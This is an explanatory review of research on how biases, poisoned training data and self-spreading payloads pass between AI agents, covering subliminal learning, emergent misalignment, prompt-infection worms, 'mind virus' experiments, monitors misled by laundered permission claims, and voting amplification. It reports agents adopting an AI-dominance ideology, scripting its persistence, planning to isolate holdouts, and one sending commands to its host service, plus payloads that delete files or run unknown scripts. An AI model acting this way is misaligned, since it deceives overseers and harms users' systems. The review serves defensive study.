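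Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the claim that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank and trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Students trained with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, against 3% when all the weights were trained. But penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values also strengthened the effect in larger add-ons, and with orders of magnitude more data even full training transmitted the preference. Developers normally use such penalties to limit unintended changes, so a cautious training recipe could make this problem worse. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden preferences also pass between models that handle images, and more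 strongly when there is more data from the teacher.

Companies often train new agents on the output of old ones. Suppose an attacker has biased a company's triage agents, and the company trains their replacements on their reports, using the same base model. Even if the company deletes every wrongly closed alert from the training data, the new agents might still pick up some of the bias. No experiment has tested this with security agents, and a judgement about evidence is harder to shift than a preference for cats, where there is no right answer.

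Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, looked for a threshold in how much training data one model needs to pick up a behavior from another. They trained one copy of GPT-2 to correct users' false statements and another to agree with them, then fine-tuned the correcting copy on number sequences written by the agreeing one. With 250 sequences, the correcting copy agreed with false statements about 94% of the time, an increase of more than 50 percentage points, and adding more sequences made little difference. They tested 100, 250 and 500 sequences but nothing in between, so the jump could be less abrupt than it looks.

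Vir and Bhatnagar also report damage to truthfulness, helpfulness and other traits. Training on numbers caused some of this damage regardless of the teacher's bias, since reasoning scores fell by about 25% even in students of an unbiased teacher. The threshold is weak evidence about current models because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the scoring relied on an automatic measure of text similarity. The threshold matches the 250 documents in the pretraining study only by coincidence.

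*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean examples can strengthen the poison's effect. The rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the trigger peaked at 74.6% when the teacher model also wrote the clean examples, compared with 33.6% when the original model wrote them. The teacher's apparently clean answers may therefore have contributed to the effect.

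### Narrow training with broad effects

Poisoned examples can also change unrelated behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for example by recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

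The control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters. The effect did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for it, for example to use in teaching. Secretly giving a user insecure code fits a malicious character, and the model may have learned that character along with the code.

Other teams have produced the effect by training models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. An attacker who fills a triage agent's training archive with false "closed as harmless" records might therefore change more than how the agent handles backup logins. But the harmful examples in these experiments usually made up the whole training set, and an attacker would probably control only a small part of the archive. Operators would also soon remove an agent that praised violence in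 one answer out of five. A more serious possibility is a model that misbehaves only when a trigger is present, which Betley and colleagues also produced.

### Why a vote may not remove a shared tilt

Suppose 101 agents run on the same model and each chooses between A and B without seeing what the others do. An attacker raises each agent's chance of choosing A from 50% to 55%. The population's average behaviour shifts by exactly as much as each agent's behaviour, so the multiplier is 1. If the agents make a million separate decisions, about 50,000 change.

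The result is different if a majority vote settles each question. For an odd number n of independent voters who each choose A with probability p, the chance that A wins is:

P(A wins) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With p = 0.55, A wins about 84% of the time among 101 agents and about 99.9% among 1,001. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century argument for majority rule, uses the same reasoning to show that a large jury is nearly always right if each juror is right slightly more than half the time. But a large group is nearly always wrong if each member leans slightly towards the wrong answer, because voting cancels random errors but not a bias that all the voters share.

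A majority vote protects well against a nudge that leaves each agent's chance of choosing the attacker's option far below 50%, but poorly if that chance was already near 50%. For example, if 21 triage agents vote independently on whether to close a suspicious login, and a nudge raises each one's chance of voting to close it from 5% to 8%, the chance that a majority votes to close it is still less than one in a million.

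These figures all assume that the votes are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. The copies read the same alert, usually with the same instructions, and tend to have difficulty with the same cases. A majority vote helped little in the rumour experiments described earlier for the same reason.

Graf and colleagues planted preferences by fine-tuning, and their largest model favoured the target company on 54% of the test questions, meaning that it gave the target the higher probability on those questions. If every copy of the model always picks the likelier answer, all the copies agree on each question, and the target wins 54% of the questions however many agents vote. If each copy instead had a 54% chance of choosing the target on any question, the target would be nearly certain to win a large vote.

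Real groups probably lie between the two cases. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' votes, the variance of the share voting for A is:

p(1 − p) · [1/n + (1 − 1/n) · ρ]

When votes are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as the group grows. With any positive correlation, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, so adding agents soon stops making the outcome more predictable. The table below gives the chance that A wins for different groups. The row for a correlation of 0.1 assumes that the agents' shared leaning varies from question to question around an average of 55%.

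| The agents | Correlation | 101 agents | 1,001 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 55% | 0 | 84% | 99.9% |
| All at 55% | 0.1 | 62% | 62% |
| All at 55% | 1 | 55% | 55% |
| Half at 55%, half at 50% | 0 | 69% | 94% |
| A fifth at 55%, the rest at 50% | 0 | 58% | 74% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the amplification, so 99.9% is an upper limit. But correlation also makes some failures more likely. If all 21 triage agents always make the same mistakes together, the group closes the suspicious login 8% of the time instead of almost never. A backdoor is an extreme case, because many agents may fail together once the trigger appears in a file they all read. Adding more votes from the same model then adds little safety.

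### When agents run on different models

A tilt in one model can still decide most votes when a population mixes models from several companies, as real populations may. The last two rows of the table assume that the other models have no leaning of their own. Among 1,001 independent agents, a tilt in half of them decides 94% of the votes, and a tilt in a fifth of them decides 74%. If the other models lean towards B, they can cancel the tilt altogether. Mixing also makes it less likely that all the agents fail on the same case.

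This protection depends on the poison staying in one model. Tampering with one company's weights does not change another's, and subliminal learning through number lists is weak or absent between different base models. But competing developers train on much of the same web text. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in one large open training collection and all of the documents in two others. A poisoned page in that archive could end up in the training data of several supposedly independent models, although each developer's filters might treat it differently.

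Hidden preferences can also cross between model families when the data consists of ordinary writing. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model answer everyday requests briefly while secretly favouring a target such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism. They removed answers that mentioned or visibly favoured the target, trained models from other families on the rest, and asked each model to name its favourite in the relevant category. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%. Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan 74% of the time and Catholicism 40%. After training on clean data, the same models never named either.

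This is probably because the answers still contained traces of the preference. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) links the transfer to small differences in word choice, and Feng and colleagues note that people and models can often recognise the preference from the data. Word associations carry over from one model to another, unlike the quirks of a particular set of weights.

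Phantom transfer also needs a much larger share of the data than a simple backdoor does. In the main experiments, the whole training set came from the biased teacher. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. An attacker would therefore have to supply a large part of a fine-tuning set, for instance by publishing one that several companies adopt. The effect also varied widely between models. After training on the same data, the Qwen model named Reagan 96% of the time, while Gemma-4-12B named him only 6% of the time.

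## How a bias or an idea passes from agent to agent

An attacker who cannot poison a model may still be able to influence one agent, for example through a file it reads. To affect other agents, the change in its behavior then has to spread through messages, shared files and stored notes. In covert transfer, agents pass on a bias without stating it in any message. In open persuasion, they state an idea or an instruction and often ask other agents to spread it.

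### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of others that one infected individual infects. Here, an infected agent is one that has adopted the payload and can pass it on. If R stays above 1, each step brings more new infections than the last. If R is below 1, the chain eventually dies out, but it can still do damage first. The expected number of infected agents, including the first, is then 1 / (1 − R), or 2 agents for an R of 0.5 and 10 agents for an R of 0.9.

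*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks R down into five factors:

R = λ · τ · d · s · p

λ is how many contacts an infected agent has per day, and τ is how many days it stays active. The other three are probabilities: that the message arrives (d), that it works on the reader (s), and that the reader stores it in a form that outlasts the session (p). Suppose an infected triage agent hands over four cases a day for four days, 75% of the handovers include the payload, a quarter of those convince the reader, and a quarter of the convinced readers save it. R is then 16 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the outbreak fades after about four agents. If half of the convinced readers save it, R is 1.5 and the payload can take over the team.

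The formula assumes that infected agents act independently and that there are always plenty of uninfected ones. Neither assumption holds for long in a team of twenty, so R describes the start of an outbreak better than its later course.

Many experiments arrange agents in a chain, where each agent writes only to the next. R cannot exceed 1 in a chain, so these experiments measure how much of a change survives each hop. Whether the change would grow in a real population also depends on how many new agents each carrier meets.

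### Covert transfer through a favourite number

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a subliminal cue can travel along such a chain. Telling a model to love a particular three-digit number can make it more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite, although the two have no obvious connection. The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a single agent and, for each target animal, kept the ten that most increased the chance of the agent naming it.

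They then set up chains of six agents, all running on Qwen2.5-7B. In the first agent's system prompt, they told it to love the number, and in a user message they asked it to get everyone to mention the number often. The other five had ordinary system prompts. Each agent answered the message it received and wrote a request to the next agent. Afterwards, they showed each agent the messages it had sent or received and asked 200 times for its favourite animal. They ran 20 conversations for each number and discarded the less than 1% that mentioned the target animal.

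Talking about any number can change which animals a model names, so Weckbecker and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random numbers as a control. In the chains that targeted lions, the sixth agent named lions 3.1 times as often as an agent that had not taken part in any conversation, but only 2.1 times as often as after conversations about random numbers. The table compares the chosen numbers with random ones, averaged over the ten chosen numbers.

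| Target animal | 1st agent | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 217.3× | 6.7× | 3.8× | 1.4× | 1.9× | 2.0× |
| Lion | 20.2× | 6.3× | 5.0× | 3.3× | 2.0× | 2.1× |
| Kangaroo | 5.6× | 5.7× | 3.7× | 2.1× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| Penguin | 3.4× | 1.8× | 1.4× | 1.5× | 1.1× | 1.0× |
| Median of all ten animals | 5.1× | 2.3× | 1.8× | 1.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |

The effect was statistically significant for nearly all of the ten animals in the first three agents, but for only three in the sixth. It made little difference whether the conversation ended with the last agent or went back up the chain. The effect usually dropped most sharply after the first agent, the only one with the number in its system prompt.

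The absolute changes are smaller than these multiples suggest. If a model names chimpanzees once in 10,000 answers, a twentyfold increase raises that to one in 500. The transfer was also only partly covert. No message named the animal, but the agents had been asked to praise an arbitrary number, and a person reading their messages would probably notice the praise.

A second experiment looked for an effect on truthfulness, using three-agent chains and 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Weckbecker and colleagues picked the ten numbers that made a single agent most accurate and the ten that made it least accurate. After the conversation, the accuracy gap between the best and worst numbers was 1.8 percentage points in the first agent, 1.5 in the second and 1.3 (about nine questions) in the third. Comparing the two extremes exaggerates the effect, and the average gap between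 the two sets was only 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 points.

Having a conversation about numbers lowered the model's accuracy more than the choice of number did. The model answered 78.7% of the questions correctly without a conversation and between 70.5% and 74.6% after one. An explicit instruction to be evil lowered its accuracy to 63.4%. Untruthfulness therefore does transfer covertly in this setting, but very weakly.

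The effect also depends on the agents sharing a model. Weckbecker and colleagues note that each model has its own associations between numbers and concepts, so an agent on a different model might repeat the number without showing a stronger preference for lions. It could still relay the number to an agent on the original model, but no experiment has tested such a mixed chain. The researchers found the effect in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen, after searching for suitable numbers in each.

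A bias that weakens at each hop can still grow in total if each agent passes it to several others. Suppose each hop halves the bias and each agent passes it to three new agents. Each step then has three times as many agents with half as much bias each, so the total bias across them grows by half. But after five hops each agent has only 1/32 of the original bias, so an attacker would gain little unless a great many agents were close to undecided.

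### Early experiments with open messages

An agent can object to open persuasion, but a message can also contain instructions for copying itself. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) hid such instructions in emails, PDFs and web pages. They instructed the agent that read the text to drop its task, do something for the attacker and repeat the whole text to the next agent. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

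When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, an instruction that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent, while a self-copying version could compromise longer chains. Copying mattered less when every agent saw the full conversation. For data theft, the non-copying instruction even worked better in groups of more than three agents, probably because copying the text made an already complicated task harder.

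Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. One infected agent led to the infection of the whole town in about 4.7 turns with 10 agents and 10.7 turns with 50. The number of infected agents rose almost exponentially at first, then levelled off as uninfected ones ran out.

Whether the infection lasted depended on how important the agents' memory system rated the infectious text. Before each conversation, an agent retrieved the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, with a language model rating importance from 1 to 10. The infectious text included a request for the top rating, and GPT-4o gave it a 10. Without that request, the average rating was 1.9, agents retrieved other memories instead, and the infection disappeared after three turns. In the formula, changing p alone moved R from above 1 to below it.

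Lee and Tiwari found that labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced successful attacks by only 5%. When they combined the labels with a special symbol that set agents' text apart from users' text, none of their attacks succeeded. However, they wrote these attacks by hand, and an automated search might find some that succeed.

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, tried to spread falsehoods without asking other agents to copy them. They trained one agent to support its answers with detailed evidence, invented if necessary, and then edited its weights to replace one fact with a falsehood, such as the wrong sport for a baseball player. This agent joined four unaltered ones in a group chat, where each agent spoke three times. The agents ran on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

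After the chat, the unaltered agents gave the false answer 22–51% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. For offensive falsehoods, the rate was 10–18%. The training in persuasion mattered for some models, raising adoption with Vicuna 7B from 23% to 42% on one set of questions. Neither change to the weights noticeably affected scores on a standard test of general knowledge.

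The falsehoods also persisted after the chat. Agents that later drew on stored transcripts gave the false answer 19–51% of the time, or 2–23% for the offensive falsehoods. But many of the questions were obscure, and an agent with no firm belief is easier to mislead. Without any prompting, the models answered only 13–51% of the questions correctly.

The other agents also influenced the altered one. On the same questions, the altered Vicuna agent gave the false answer 99% of the time alone but 63% of the time in the group. The share of unaltered Vicuna agents that adopted a falsehood fell from 46% in a group of two to 29% in a group of ten. The average number that adopted it still rose, from 0.46 to about 2.6, because the larger group had nine unaltered agents instead of one. Every agent in the chat could read the altered agent's messages, so these figures do not show whether the agents that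 adopted a falsehood could have convinced others by themselves.

### Mind viruses in a coding team

Newer models are less likely to follow text that tells them to abandon their task. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an idea could spread among these models by ordinary persuasion. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on.

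Their first experiment used six coding agents that shared a workspace and a list of programming tasks. One agent had a system prompt containing a payload and could do nothing except send direct messages. Each payload promoted the welfare of whales, the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country, or the dominance of AI over humans. The researchers regarded the first two as benign and the last two as harmful.

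It is hard to guess what makes an idea contagious, so the researchers used a simple form of artificial evolution. In each round, the language model Kimi K2.5 altered a pool of payloads, and the versions that spread best went on to the next. The process typically took nine rounds.

At the end of each run, the system warned the agents that it was about to erase their context and gave them a last chance to write in their memory files. Another model scored each file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which meant that the agent had clearly advocated the idea in its notes. The researchers had also tried scoring the conversations and questioning the agents afterwards, but both methods gave noisy results.

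The benign payloads spread in most of the models. The payload about AI dominance spread in Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku agents switched from its work to designing software for interpreting whale calls. Gemini agents that adopted the idea of AI dominance often wrote scripts to keep the message in place and discussed how to isolate agents that had not adopted it. More dangerous actions were rare, but in one of 20 runs an agent sent commands to the service that hosted its machine.

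Most of this spread came from one persistent agent that could message everyone. In a second arrangement, the first agent could message only one colleague, which could message the other four. Far fewer agents became infected, because the go-between usually failed to convince the rest. This arrangement is closer to a company where only a few agents deal with outsiders, and there an attacker depends on those agents to persuade the others. However, the researchers had evolved these payloads for direct contact, and payloads evolved to spread through a go-between might do better.

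### A chain of agents that forget

In the second experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, two agents met for ten turns each. The system then erased their context, keeping only their files, and any infected agent went on to meet new agents. One of the files was a self-description that the system inserted into the agent's system prompt every time the agent started, a feature borrowed from OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents. An agent counted as infected if its files contained the payload and would probably lead it to spread the payload again.

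Some payloads from the coding experiment failed at once, while others lasted ten hops but lost most of their original meaning. The researchers therefore evolved new payloads, testing them over two hops. Even then, many ideas changed as agents reworded them. A payload about American technological dominance became a remark about the Linux system the agents ran on. The share of agents infected at each hop did not fall as the ideas changed, so payloads kept spreading after losing most of what the attacker wanted to convey.

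The most reliable method evolution produced was asking each agent to copy the text word for word. Four payloads that used this method each called for a different action: creating a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly labeling a programmer's saved work, deleting a user's files, and running a script from an unknown source. All four spread over several hops in both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth, meant to steal secrets, never spread in Claude Haiku.

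Agents that stored the payload in their self-description infected 55% of the agents they met, while those that saved it in another file infected only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. This weakness comes from the design as much as from the model, since many systems do not let agents edit their own system prompts.

The successful payloads often referred to consciousness, surviving the loss of memory and keeping a tradition alive, and they presented harmful actions as useful maintenance. Kimi K2.5 put most of these themes into its payloads before any selection, so the fact that they are common among successful payloads does not show that they help payloads spread. When the researchers had a model rewrite the payloads without these themes, the harmful ideologies generally spread less well, while the payloads that called for an action were affected less consistently.

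Agents did not always copy the payload exactly, which made natural selection possible. In runs of 20 hops, some altered versions became more infectious than the originals, for instance after an agent softened a demanding tone. A payload's R can therefore rise during an outbreak without further work by the attacker.

### Which agents resist

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the payloads that called for an action. Even when its self-description contained the payload, it refused to spread it and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although GPT-5.4 had resisted the idea of AI dominance in the coding team. General ability is therefore a poor predictor of resistance, which probably depends more on whether a model was trained to distrust text that copies itself.

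Agents with an empty self-description picked up the payloads more often than those with the standard one. Agents with work to do spread them less, usually because they were busy with a task and forgot to pass them on. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious of what they read there.

The most effective protection was a short paragraph in the self-description warning that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and that any request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. With this warning, the action payloads stopped spreading altogether, and some agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the payload from its files. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve payloads that could overcome the warning. They tested more than 150 over 15 rounds, and none spread past the first hop.

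That test used only Claude Haiku 4.5, and its method tends to produce explicit requests to spread, which are what the warning describes. A payload that spreads without an explicit request, like the favourite number in the covert experiment, might not trigger the warning. An agent that takes the warning literally might also refuse a legitimate request to forward an instruction, which is a normal part of teamwork.

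### How an unverified claim becomes a fact

Rewording usually weakens a message, but it can make a doubtful claim look certain. A triage agent might note that, according to an unverified message, the backup service has permission to log in at night. If the next agent writes only that the service has permission, the claim looks more certain without any new evidence. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) calls this verification-status laundering.

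Hu first measured the effect of removing the caveat. Language models acting as safety monitors had to approve or refuse 40 actions that were acceptable only with permission, such as giving a contractor access to company data. The requests included a claim that somebody had authorised the action. Removing the words that marked this claim as unverified raised approvals from 5% to 60% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 9% to 98% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 48% to nearly 100% in GPT-4o-mini. Some monitors ignored the caveat. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, approved 4% of the actions with no claim of permission and 99% with a claim marked as unverified.

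Models often drop the caveat during ordinary processing, without any attacker. Five models lost it in 10–13% of cases when summarising messages, and five models lost it in 36–90% of cases when shortening notes for storage in memory. Even at a 36% loss rate, the caveat would survive three rounds of shortening only about a quarter of the time, if each round were independent.

When Hu passed the requests through a summariser and then a memory step, three monitors approved 57–81% of the risky actions, compared with 5% or less when the caveat was intact. Part of this change came from a general loss of caution, since the monitors were reacting to the caveat rather than judging which requests were dangerous. With the caveat intact, they also refused 47–100% of harmless requests, and after the two steps they refused none of them.

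A better summariser only partly solved the problem. It kept the wording of the caveat 98% of the time, but monitors still approved 43–48% of the risky actions. One likely reason is that the summaries put the permission first and the caveat last, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim. Instructing monitors to reject unverified claims worked for two models, but it made a third model more vulnerable and caused a fourth to refuse many legitimate requests. Hu suggests storing the verification status in a separate data field attached to the claim, so that models cannot remove it when they paraphrase, but did not build this.

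Most of the models in this study were small, and larger ones may summarise more carefully. But an attacker would need to do very little to exploit this weakness. Agents pass the false claim on because it looks like a relevant fact. It doesn't have to include an instruction to spread it, so a warning about self-spreading ideas would not help.

### When a change grows and when it fades

If an infected agent infects a share p of the agents it meets, it has to meet more than 1/p new agents for R to exceed 1. In the chain of forgetful agents, the action payloads infected the next agent in about half of the meetings, averaged over the two ways of storing them. They would therefore spread through a population where each infected agent meets more than about two new agents before someone cleans it up. If the agents kept the payload in an ordinary file, each would have to meet about six.

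On a public forum, one post can reach every agent, so an infection should grow much more easily. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) multiplies the success rate of a prompt injection by the number of readers, and calculates that even the most resistant model it considers would pass the threshold for growth on a forum with more than ten agents. This assumes that every agent reads every post and that each infected agent writes a post as effective as the one that infected it.

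Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the second assumption failed in practice. They built a small copy of Moltbook and evolved payloads for it. Some posts infected the first agent, but that agent's posts were vague reflections on the original and didn't infect any other agents. The one partial success relied on conventional malware, with a post that persuaded agents to run a script that overwrote their self-descriptions with the payload.

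The experiments that followed a change over several hops gave these results:

| What spread | Conditions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bias linked to a number (Weckbecker and colleagues) | Six agents on one model | Shrank with distance and had mostly gone by the sixth agent |
| A self-copying instruction (Lee and Tiwari) | Agents rated the memory as important | Grew until every agent was infected |
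| A self-copying instruction (Lee and Tiwari) | Agents gave the memory a low rating | Died out after three turns |
| An action, copied word for word (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Private meetings, editable self-description | Infected about half of the agents at each hop |
| An ideology in the agents' own words (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Private meetings, editable self-description | Often kept spreading but lost its content |
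| An ideology (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Coding team with one go-between | Usually stopped at the second hop |
| A post (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Copy of a social network | Stopped at the second hop |

A change therefore grew only if agents copied it almost exactly, it was stored in a part of memory that the agent would consult again, and its readers had not been warned. If any of these conditions was missing, the change usually faded or turned into something the attacker had not intended. Laundering is an exception, because a false claim can become more convincing as it loses detail.

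Spread can also be more uneven than an average suggests. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) traces who infected whom in 12 runs of an attack that moves between agents' memories. Of the 318 infected agents, 53% infected nobody, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. When spread is this uneven, many outbreaks probably end early by chance even if R is above 1, and a defender can prevent most of the spread by protecting the few most active agents.

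Cleaning infected agents lowers R, but it may not be enough to stop a very contagious payload. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses success rates measured in experiments to project how a worm would spread through a network, assuming every agent has five contacts per cycle. If operators clean 5% of the infected agents in each cycle, the projected R is between 21 and 32. If they clean half, R is still above 1, and 37–58% of the agents remain infected in the long run because cleaned agents can catch the worm again.

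There is little sign of such growth on Moltbook. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts from before mid-March 2026 and found roughly 2,000 attempts, from about 400 accounts, to start something like a mind virus. In nearly every case, one account or a small group of automated accounts wrote most of the related posts, and the activity ended soon after those accounts stopped posting. The nearest exception was a mock religion that other agents kept discussing for a while, though people may have helped to keep it going. A worm did spread among agents in a Microsoft test, but an attacker may not need one on a public forum, where any post can already reach any agent. Flooding the forum from many accounts may be easier than writing a message that agents will copy.

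## When a group amplifies a nudge and whether it recovers

An agent can influence other agents without sending them anything designed to spread. If triage agents see that others have been closing backup logins, they may close more of them too, and those closures influence the rest. This feedback can make the group's shift larger than the nudge that started it. It also affects whether the shift lasts after the attacker leaves.

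### Where the multiplier comes from

Suppose the agents in a group close a certain kind of alert with average probability m. Each agent sees some of its colleagues' choices, and its response function turns what it sees into its own probability of closing the alert. Averaging over everything the agents are likely to see gives a function F, where F(m) is their average probability after they have reacted to an average of m. The group comes to rest when these reactions reproduce the average that caused them:

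m = F(m)

A nudge that adds a small amount e to every agent's probability changes this to m = F(m) + e. If s is the slope of F at the old resting point m₀, then F(m) is roughly m₀ + s(m − m₀), and rearranging gives:

m − m₀ ≈ e / (1 − s)

The agents first shift by e, then react to that shift by moving another s·e, then s²·e, and so on. These steps add up to e / (1 − s), so the multiplier is 1 / (1 − s). A nudge of 2 percentage points moves the group by 4 points if s is 0.5 and by 20 points if s is 0.9. If agents ignore one another, s is 0 and the multiplier is 1. If they tend to do the opposite of their colleagues, s is negative and the group dampens the nudge.

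The formula works only for small shifts because real response functions are curved. Once a group has moved 20 points, the slope is probably no longer 0.9.

If s is greater than 1, each reaction is larger than the one before, so the resting point is unstable. A tiny disturbance then sends the group away from it until the curve flattens out. Such a group often has two stable resting points with an unstable one between them, so it can jump from one stable point to the other and stay there.

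### A forecast made before the attack

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, measured a response function for triage agents and used it to predict the effect of an attack. Twelve agents, all running on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, repeatedly judged the same alert about a data transfer to a backup vendor. Each round had twelve meetings between random pairs. In each meeting, both agents chose whether to escalate or dismiss the alert without seeing the other's choice. Each agent then stored both choices in a memory of its last five meetings. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some of the agents with committed agents that always dismissed the alert and gave a fixed, expert-sounding reason.

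The forecast used only records from before the attackers arrived. From twelve such runs, Magistrali and Shani calculated g(d), the average probability that an agent dismissed the alert when it remembered d dismissals by its partners. If k of the N agents are attackers and the honest agents dismiss with probability m, the chance that a remembered choice is a dismissal is about:

φ = [(N − k) · m + k] / N

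Treating the five memories as independent gives the group's response:

F(m) = Σ C(5, d) · φᵈ · (1 − φ)⁵⁻ᵈ · g(d), summed over d from 0 to 5

Solving m = F(m) gives the forecast. Magistrali and Shani recorded their predictions before running the attacks, and ran each attack four times.

| Attackers among 12 agents | Predicted dismissals by honest agents | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
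| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

Without attackers, the honest agents dismissed the alert about 54% of the time. The test of the forecast was easy to pass, because it allowed an error of 5 points and a guess of 65% in every case would have passed. Still, that guess would have been off by 2.9 points on average, compared with 0.6 for the forecast. Some of the forecast's accuracy was luck, because the curve understated how strongly the agents responded, the formula overstated how many dismissals they remembered, and the two errors partly cancelled.

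At the resting point without attackers, the fitted curve has a slope of 0.466, which gives a multiplier of about 1.9. On this curve, two attackers among twelve agents would directly raise the honest agents' dismissal rate by about 4 points, and feedback would bring the total increase to between 6 and 7 points. With six attackers, the slope falls to 0.307 and the multiplier to 1.4, because fewer honest agents are left to react to one another.

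The same curve also predicted the results for groups of 24 and 48 reasonably well. When half the agents were attackers, the honest ones dismissed the alert 68.8% of the time in groups of 12, 68.1% in groups of 24 and 67.4% in groups of 48. The effect therefore depended on the attackers' share of the group rather than their number. All ten forecasts in this set were too high, by 0.7 to 3.3 points. A straight line fitted to the same records had an average error of 1.0 points, compared with 2.3 for the detailed curve.

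The prompt for these agents set a reward of 100 points for matching a partner's choice and a penalty of 50 for differing. The multiplier of 1.9 therefore applies to agents instructed to coordinate, and triage agents without such instructions might influence one another much less.

### Alerts that look alike to a single agent

Two of the alerts differed only in a minor log record, which was missing in one and late in the other. An agent working alone dismissed the alert with the missing record 38.8% of the time and the one with the late record 34.5% of the time. In attack-free groups, the rates were about 26% and 54%. The small gap for lone agents came partly from the order in which the prompt listed the two actions, and almost disappeared when dismissal was listed first.

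The group moved the alerts much further apart and reversed their order, and the new order is the one the evidence supports. Multiplying the original difference could not have reversed the order. A memory full of colleagues' choices probably changes how an agent judges the alert, so an agent with an empty memory is a poor guide to the group's behavior. Agents that remembered no dismissals of the alert with the missing record dismissed it 21% of the time, while agents that remembered five dismissed it 66% of the time. Magistrali and Shani also tried giving a single agent invented memories, but this produced a prediction for the alert with complete records that was 18 points too high.

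In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found similar reversals in a game that rewards pairs of agents for choosing the same word. Groups of 24 sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents had, sometimes developed one where single agents had none, and sometimes settled on the word that single agents liked less. Chance decided many outcomes in small groups, but large enough groups that reached agreement always settled on the same word.

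The forecasts were much less accurate for the alert with the missing record. With six attackers, Magistrali and Shani expected the honest agents to dismiss it 43% of the time by the end of a five-round attack and 48% by the end of a thirty-round one, but the measured rates were 58% and 60%. One reason may be that agents rarely remember many dismissals in normal operation. The attack-free records contained only 11 decisions by agents that remembered five dismissals, so the curve was least reliable at the high counts the attack produced.

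The attackers' arguments mattered too. In another test on this alert, three attackers that gave reasons raised dismissals by 21 points, while three that gave none raised them by 7. A forecast that only counts dismissals doesn't account for this difference.

A clear rule made the agents much harder to influence. Magistrali and Shani wrote an alert under a policy that forbade dismissal if a required record was missing. A single agent dismissed it less than 0.2% of the time, and a group without attackers about 1.1%. Six silent attackers barely changed the group's rate, while six that gave reasons raised it about fourfold, but only to 4.9%. This result fits the earlier finding that small cues mostly affect decisions that are close to even.

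### Letting agents see each other's reasons

Honest agents might rely less on the attackers' arguments if they could read one another's reasons. Magistrali and Shani tested this by storing a one-sentence explanation next to each honest choice. With three attackers and the alert with the missing record, dismissals rose from 25.5% to 46.7% when these reasons were hidden, but fell slightly, from 42.9% to 40.8%, when they were visible. The attack had no measurable success when reasons were visible, but most of the difference between the two conditions arose because dismissals started higher with visible reasons.

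A stricter experiment used the alert with complete records. The researchers copied each group after 15 rounds and continued it with and without six attackers. They compared genuine reasons with hidden ones and with random words of the same length. They also counted how often the attackers captured the group, meaning at least three quarters of the honest agents' latest choices were dismissals for three rounds in a row.

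| What agents saw | Dismissals without attackers | Dismissals with attackers | Captured groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons from honest agents | 55.9% | 69.9% | 6 of 6 |
| Genuine reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% | 6 of 6 |
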